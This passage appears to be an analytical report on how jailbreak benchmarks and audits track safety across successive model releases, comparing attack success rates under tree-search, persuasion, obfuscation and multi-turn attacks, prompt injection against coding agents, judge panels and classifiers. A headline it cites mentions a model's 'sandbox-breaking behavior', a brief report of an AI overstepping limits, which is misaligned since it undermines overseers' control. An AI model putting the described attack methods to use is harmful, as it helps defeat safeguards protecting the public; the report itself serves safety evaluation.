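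The researchers give three reasons for this design. Every model gets the same prompts, which makes comparisons fairer and easier to reproduce than running a separate search against each model. The resource-intensive searches happen once, when the benchmark is built. Updating the benchmark takes little human work, so its makers can replace prompts before developers have trained on them. The researchers say the benchmark does not replace red-teaming, in which people or programs search for new weaknesses in a particular model.

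The *AI Security Leaderboard* also uses fixed attacks, but assembles them from 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. It counts a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

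FAR.AI's minimal standard leaves out adaptive attacks because an iterative search would take too many resources to run on 1,500 combinations across several models and hundreds of requests. FAR.AI acknowledges that adaptive attacks can work better on the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. It argues that a low bar is still informative because a model that fails against low-effort, well-known techniques clearly lacks safeguards that other companies already use.

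Because FAR.AI samples combinations at random, it could test models on 1,000 new combinations of the same blocks next year and still compare retention, an advantage it doesn't discuss. The share of sampled combinations that are universal jailbreaks estimates the share in the whole collection of 100 million. For xAI's Grok 4.5 it was 63 in 1,000, or 6.3%, with a margin of about 1.5 points either way. A new sample would estimate the same quantity, and no developer could have trained on its exact prompts, though developers could still train against the blocks. Once FAR.AI adds new blocks, the collection being sampled changes, and it would have to test the old model again.

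The leaderboard already includes one such comparison. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 about two weeks apart with the same combinations. With the expert's combinations, the number of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons fell from 10 to zero, while the numbers in the other four fields each stayed about the same or rose. The random combinations produced more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. Since the attacks were the same, the mixed result can't be due to a change in the suite.

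For the strongest models, the suite is too easy to show a change in either direction. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or its successor on the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5, and none for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But even if about 0.3% of combinations worked, or roughly 300,000 out of 100 million, a random sample of 1,000 could contain none. One release could therefore have many more working combinations than the other without the test revealing it.

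### Whether rankings survive renewal

A renewed suite would be easier to use if it ranked models in the same order as the old one, even when their ASRs changed. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues tested this by building a second benchmark with none of the prompts from the first. They compared how the two ranked ten models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was 0.822, which means that 41 of the 45 pairs of models kept their order. Across five variations of the benchmark, including a larger set of prompts and different development models, tau averaged 0.893.

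That is strong agreement, but the ten models in this test were very different, and a retention comparison usually involves two similar ones. One model had an ASR of 7.0% and another had 97.4%, and almost any suite would put those two in the same order. On the original benchmark, only 32 of the 45 pairs had 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The 4 pairs that switched order may well have been among the other 13, in which case the switches would be mostly noise. An earlier and a later checkpoint of one model could easily be that close.

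The models' ASRs changed much more between versions of the benchmark than their ranking did. The average ASR across the ten models was 53.1% with prompts picked at random from the pool and 81.8% with the prompts that had worked on the most development models. The models and the pool were the same, so the selection rule alone added almost 29 points. Adding attacks or development models also tended to raise the ASR. A developer who compared an old release's score on one version with a new release's score on another could therefore mistake a better selection of prompts for a loss of safety.

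The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives weaker evidence about rankings. Random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's combinations produced 385 and 231. The order is the same, but the ratio between the two models falls from 3.5 to 1.7. With only two models above zero, the order could have matched by chance. Success rates for these models in each of the five fields give somewhat better evidence, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the random and expert sets. But both sets use the same building blocks, so this agreement may not hold for a new kind of attack.

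New kinds of attack can reverse the order of two models. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over a conversation. The change in ASR from single messages to conversations ranged from a fall of 34.74 points for Nova Lite to a rise of 55.25 for Gemini 3 Pro, which went from 18.10% to 73.35%. Nova Lite must have gone from a higher ASR than Gemini 3 Pro to a lower one, because a fall of 34.74 points means it started at 34.74% or more and ended at 65.26% or less.

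Rankings therefore seem fairly likely to hold when a benchmark replaces its prompts but keeps the same kinds of attack. When it adds a new kind, as MLCommons plans to do and FAR.AI may do, older models need to be run again because their old rankings may no longer hold.

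## Audits of successive model releases

An auditor who attacks successive releases with the same suite can avoid comparing scores from different benchmark editions. Nicola Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, did this with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that ASR halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1. Developers usually present a point release as an improvement, so this apparent loss of safety deserves a close look.

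### How the audit worked

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacker was an open model without safety training, so that it would never refuse to write an attack. A scorer flagged apparent successes while the attack ran, and a panel of five judge models from different companies reviewed them afterwards. A request counted as a successful attack if at least four judges rated the answer harmful.

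| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (adaptive) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion (one prompt, no feedback) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (adaptive) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Only the first two attacks ran in full on all three models. Iterative refinement covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a routing bug stopped the run. Franco dropped this attack for Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

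The pooled rate is the average of the tree-search and persuasion rates. The difference in this rate between the two Fable models has a margin of sampling error of only about half a percentage point. But an attacker can try both attacks on the same request. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded must lie between the higher of the two rates and their sum, which is 5.0% to 5.4% for Fable 5 and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 therefore did worse on this measure too, regardless of how many requests both attacks succeeded on.

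### A different attacker

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, and used a newer attacker model because the old one was no longer the strongest available. Nobody has tested Fable 5 with the newer attacker, and the audit did not test Fable 5.1 with the older one, so part of the rise in attack success rate may come from the change of attacker.

Franco argues that a better attacker should raise ASR about equally for every kind of attack, but ASR rose 18-fold for persuasion and much less for tree search. This argument is weaker than it looks because the attacker's skill may matter more in the persuasion attack, where it writes a single prompt, than in tree search, where a mediocre attacker can learn from refusals and try again. Franco also points out that tree search succeeded on fewer child-safety requests with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, and a stronger attacker should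 not make a model look safer. That is better evidence of a real change in the model, at least in that category.

A new attacker can change the attack success rate much more for some models than for others. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports a Gray Swan test of prompt injection against coding agents, which used an older attacker and a stronger version that had trained for longer. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on and no extra defences against injection.

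| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |

Opus 5 looks safer than both Fable models against the older attacker but less safe than both against the stronger one. Its ASR was 34 times higher against the stronger attacker, so a change of attacker could in principle produce an 18-fold rise. That seems less likely in Franco's audit, where the two attackers were similar in size and came from the same model family, whereas Gray Swan had trained its attacker on the test scenarios. Franco's old attacker was also persuasive enough to succeed on 3% of requests to Opus 4.8. That attacker is an open-weight model, so anyone could run it against Fable 5.1 for as long as Anthropic offers Fable 5.1.

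Franco also changed the scorer for tree search on Fable 5.1, and this change may matter more than the audit suggests. The scorer determines when a search has succeeded and can stop. The panel later confirmed 59.9% of the successes the scorer flagged on Fable 5, but 93.8% of those on Fable 5.1. These percentages imply that flagged searches rose by only 11%, from about 656 to 730, while confirmed successes rose by 74%, from 393 to 685.

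A lenient scorer can end a search at a borderline answer. If the panel then rejects the answer, the search counts as a failure, even though it might have succeeded if it had continued. About 263 searches on Fable 5 ended with an answer that the panel rejected. If all of them had gone on to succeed, Fable 5's ASR under tree search would have been 8.4%, almost the same as Fable 5.1's. That is an upper limit, but it means the tree-search results alone don't establish a loss of safety.

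The persuasion result doesn't have this problem. Franco used the same scorer for both models, there is no search to stop early, and the number of flagged answers rose from about 61 to about 830.

### Requests that got no answer

A model can also have a low ASR because it often returns an empty response, which no judge can rate as harmful. Across tree search and persuasion, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 only 56.1% and Fable 5.1 76.4%. If $r$ is the share of attempts that get an answer and $h$ is the share of those answers that are harmful, then

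$$\mathrm{ASR}=r\,h.$$

Franco reports $h$ for each attack, and dividing ASR by it gives $r$.

| Attack and model | Answered ($r$) | Harmful among answered ($h$) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Opus 4.8 | 84% | 10.13% | 8.52% |
| Tree search, Fable 5 | 52% | 9.74% | 5.02% |
| Tree search, Fable 5.1 | 73% | 12.07% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, Opus 4.8 | 98% | 3.07% | 3.00% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5 | 61% | 0.69% | 0.42% |
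| Persuasion, Fable 5.1 | 80% | 9.50% | 7.63% |

Under tree search, Fable 5.1 answered 1.4 times as often as Fable 5, and the share of its answers that were harmful was 1.2 times as high. More than half of the rise in attack success rate therefore came from answering more often. The paper states at one point that the harmful share was exactly the same for both models, but its table gives 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1 answered 1.3 times as often, but the harmful share was almost 14 times as high.

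The attempts that Fable 5 left unanswered can't plausibly explain the persuasion result. For Fable 5 to match Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 7.63%, more than 18% of those attempts would have had to produce harmful answers, nearly twice the rate among the attempts that Fable 5.1 answered.

Comparing only answered attempts can also mislead, because the two models answered different requests. If Fable 5 did not answer the most dangerous ones, its answers came from a milder set. Fable 5.1 could then have a higher $h$ only because it also answered some of the dangerous ones. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that both models answered.

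Which rate matters depends on the question. An empty response protects the public whatever its cause, but a developer checking whether safety training has survived needs to know the cause, because the response may not come from the model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 sits behind classifiers that flag requests about topics such as cybersecurity and biology. The system then refuses the flagged request or passes it to Opus 4.8, depending on the settings. Anthropic adjusted these safeguards for Fable 5.1 to block fewer legitimate requests, which could raise $r$ without any change to the model's training.

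The classifiers probably don't account for most of Fable 5's empty responses. Only about 9% of Franco's requests concerned cybersecurity, but Fable 5 returned empty responses to 44% of attempts. Either the classifiers reacted to many requests outside their intended subjects, or most of the empty responses had another cause, such as refusals by the model that reached the auditor as blank text.

The same problem will affect the next comparison. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. But if 55% of the tree-search attempts that Fable 5.1 left unanswered now got an answer, and those answers were harmful as often as the other answers, ASR would rise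 from 8.75% to about 10.6% even if the model itself had not changed.

### Stricter and more lenient judging

Franco kept every judge's verdict, so readers can see how the results change when fewer or more of the five judges must agree. The table pools the results for tree search and persuasion.

| Model | At least 1 judge | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
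| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest ASR no matter how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded, so Fable 5.1 appears less safe than Fable 5 under every rule. How Fable 5.1 compares with Opus 4.8 depends on the rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse when one or two judges are enough, though the difference is smaller than the sampling error, and Fable 5.1 looks clearly worse when four or five must agree. A customer moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 could therefore find either no change in safety or a large loss, depending on the rule used.

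Franco argues that judging errors don't change the gaps between models because the same panel judged all three. The table contradicts this, since Fable 5.1's ASR is 2.2 times Fable 5's under the most lenient rule and 5.0 times under the strictest. The judges also differed greatly, with one rating 66.5% of all the flagged answers harmful and another 20.0%.

The earlier version of the audit, from June 2026, shows how much a new panel can change a result. It covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with the same numbers of attempts, but used three judges and required two to agree. One of the three approved at least 99% of what it judged, so in practice one vote from either of the others was enough. That version gave Opus 4.8 an ASR of 11.51% under tree search, compared with 8.52% from the later panel, and 7.6% for tree search and persuasion together, compared with 5.76%. If Franco had kept the old result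 for Opus 4.8 and used the new panel only for Fable 5.1, the gap between the two models would have been 0.6 points instead of 2.4.

Nobody has checked the panel against human judgement on a large scale. Franco read a sample of the answers that Fable 5.1 gave under persuasion and that all five judges rated harmful. About a fifth of them opened like a refusal or a warning and then gave the requested content. A judge that reads only the opening would rate these answers safe, and a comparison that relied on such a judge could miss most of this kind of loss of safety training.

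### Gains and losses by subject

Under tree search, ASR for child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 (76 requests broken) to 5.5% on Fable 5.1 (41 requests). The rate for privacy stayed the same, and the rates for all eight other categories rose. The largest rise was for economic and other crime, from 2.9% to 11.3%.

Even the gain in child safety appears only under tree search. Persuasion broke one child-safety request on Fable 5 and 34 on Fable 5.1, so the total for both attacks barely changed, from 77 to 75. A developer who had worked on this weakness and retested it only with tree search would report an improvement and miss that persuasion, the cheaper attack, largely offset it.

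The mix of requests can also change which of two models has the higher ASR when their rates are close. Under tree search, Fable 5.1 has a slightly higher ASR than Opus 4.8, 8.75% against 8.52%. If the ten categories were weighted equally instead of by number of requests, the rates would be about 7.8% for Fable 5.1 and 8.4% for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8's worst results were in areas where the Fable models have extra protection. Tree search and persuasion together succeeded in 21.9% of attempts against Opus 4.8 that involved developing software exploits, and in none of those against either Fable model. The Fable models' classifiers probably explain at least part of this difference, so the result is useful to customers assessing the product but is weak evidence about the model's own training.

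### Known attacks and newer models

The fixed attacks in Franco's audit disguised each request in six ways, such as encoding it or placing it in a standard role-play. They succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. These per-attempt rates understate the risk per request, because each request had six chances. But even if each success broke a different request, the any-of-6 ASR would be only 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, compared with 8.52% and 5.02% for tree search. A retention comparison using only these fixed attacks would have made both models look almost perfectly safe.

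*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that published attacks generally had a lower ASR on newer models, especially within one family. The researchers applied 11 attacks to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on four Llama and eight GPT models. Their judge, a small fine-tuned model, removes irrelevant text from a response before deciding whether the rest fully answers the question. It agreed with human labels on 95% of 330 difficult cases. The researchers take the lower ASR as a sign that safety training has improved.

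Three other explanations could contribute to the trend:

- The researchers prepared the prompts with Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o mini, wherever an attack needed a target or a helper model. Against the newer models, some of the prompts are therefore transfer attacks.
- Developers had time to train newer models on attacks that were already public.
- Some attacks depend on complicated instructions that a model may fail to follow. The researchers noticed this with small models, whose answers were sometimes too confused to count as successes.

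The last of these probably works against the trend, because newer models tend to be better at following instructions. The other two would make newer models look safer than they are, and researchers can't separate them from a general improvement using the published results. They could separate them by preparing new prompts on every model and comparing attacks published before and after each model was trained. If ASR fell only for the older attacks, training on known attacks would be the likely reason.

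Franco's results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Tree search and persuasion methods were also public long before Anthropic released these models, yet they still worked when an attacker model used them to write new prompts. It seems easier to train a model to recognise a fixed disguise than to resist a method that produces different wording each time.

### How Anthropic compares its own releases

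Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 compares the model with Fable 5 on many of the same tests. The table shows selected results as failure rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, model alone | 3.1% | 5.3% | fixed requests |
| Plain harmful requests, on claude.ai | 0.5% | 0.5% | fixed requests |
| Child-safety conversations, model alone | 12% | 16% | simulated user follows a written plan |
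| Self-harm conversations, model alone | 42% | 40% | simulated user follows a written plan |
| Prompt injection, any of 15 attempts | 6.5% | 1.0% | fixed attacks from competitions |

The rise on plain requests is well outside the reported margins of error, and the test did not involve Franco's attackers or judges. Anthropic's policy experts also found the new model somewhat more susceptible to harmful requests presented as something legitimate, such as an academic exercise. In single answers, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then supply related practical details, much like the answers that Franco read. Two separate tests point to the same weakness, which makes it more likely that the persuasion result reflects a real change in the model, though they can't confirm the size of that change.

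On claude.ai, the company's consumer service, a system prompt (instructions the model receives before every conversation) removed the difference on plain requests. Someone who tested only the consumer product would therefore miss the loss of safety that a business would see when using the model without those instructions.

The conversation tests are less informative because their margins of error are 5 or 6 points for child safety and 14 for self-harm, so they could miss a loss as large as the one on plain requests. They come close to a re-run procedure, though, because another Claude model plays the user, following the same written plan but varying its messages with the answers.

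Anthropic is more open about some changes to its tests than others. For an automated attack on the cybersecurity safeguards, the system card lists the changes since the last report, including that Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and used a newer model to detect cheating by the attacker. The company then retested Fable 5 and two other earlier models on the revised version, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. For the competition attacks, it stopped reporting results for models that the competitors had originally targeted, because attacks tailored to a model would make that model look worse than its successors.

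Most of the harmful-request tables have only a note that earlier models' results differ from those in previous system cards because of "routine evaluation updates". This suggests that rates can be compared within a card but not between cards. The note does not specify whether the requests, the judge or both changed.

Updating the judge alone can greatly change the measured attack success rate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested an existing judging method using four successively stronger models as the judge. With the strongest, GPT-5.1, the method missed every successful attack in their test. A developer who made the same upgrade between two releases without rescoring the old answers could report that its new model was perfectly safe, even if attacks still succeeded.

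Comparing each release only with recent ones can also hide a slow decline. Anthropic, for example, describes Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on harmful requests. If ASR rose by one point in each of five successive releases, on a test with a two-point margin, a developer could correctly describe each model in its system card as comparable to the last, even though ASR had risen by five points overall. Also testing each release against a fixed older model would reveal the increase.

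### Audits and laboratory studies

Auditors of a commercial service may not know which model they are testing. In the coding test with the older attacker, a classifier redirected 99% of the requests addressed to Fable 5 and 95% of those addressed to Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. The two ASRs, 9.7% and 9.3%, therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and again no attack on them succeeded, while some attacks succeeded on Fable 5 itself. The fall in ASR from 86.9% to 56.9% therefore reflects, at least in part, a difference between the models.

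Settings can also change without the auditor noticing. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier runs "without thinking" had let newer Claude models reason before answering, because Anthropic's service had begun to turn reasoning on by default. Gray Swan has since corrected the results. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers control such settings, and they can repeat the training with other random seeds or test every intermediate checkpoint. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, could see which stage of training made Tulu 3 easier to attack. Franco, however, can't tell whether Fable 5.1's weakness to persuasion comes from new training data, a different training method or a deliberate effort to reduce unnecessary refusals.

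Laboratory studies mostly leave out the filters, system prompts and redirected requests that determine what a customer receives. Fine-tuning studies usually examine one change at a time, while a commercial release combines many. None of these studies would have shown that a new version of a leading model had become much more vulnerable to persuasion attacks while its resistance to tree-search attacks changed far less.

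A developer can best combine the two approaches, because it can keep every old release, switch the filters on and off, and record which model produced each answer. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives separate prompt-injection success rates for redirected and direct answers. The same breakdown for jailbreaks would show how much of Fable 5's resistance came from the model and how much from the classifiers around it.
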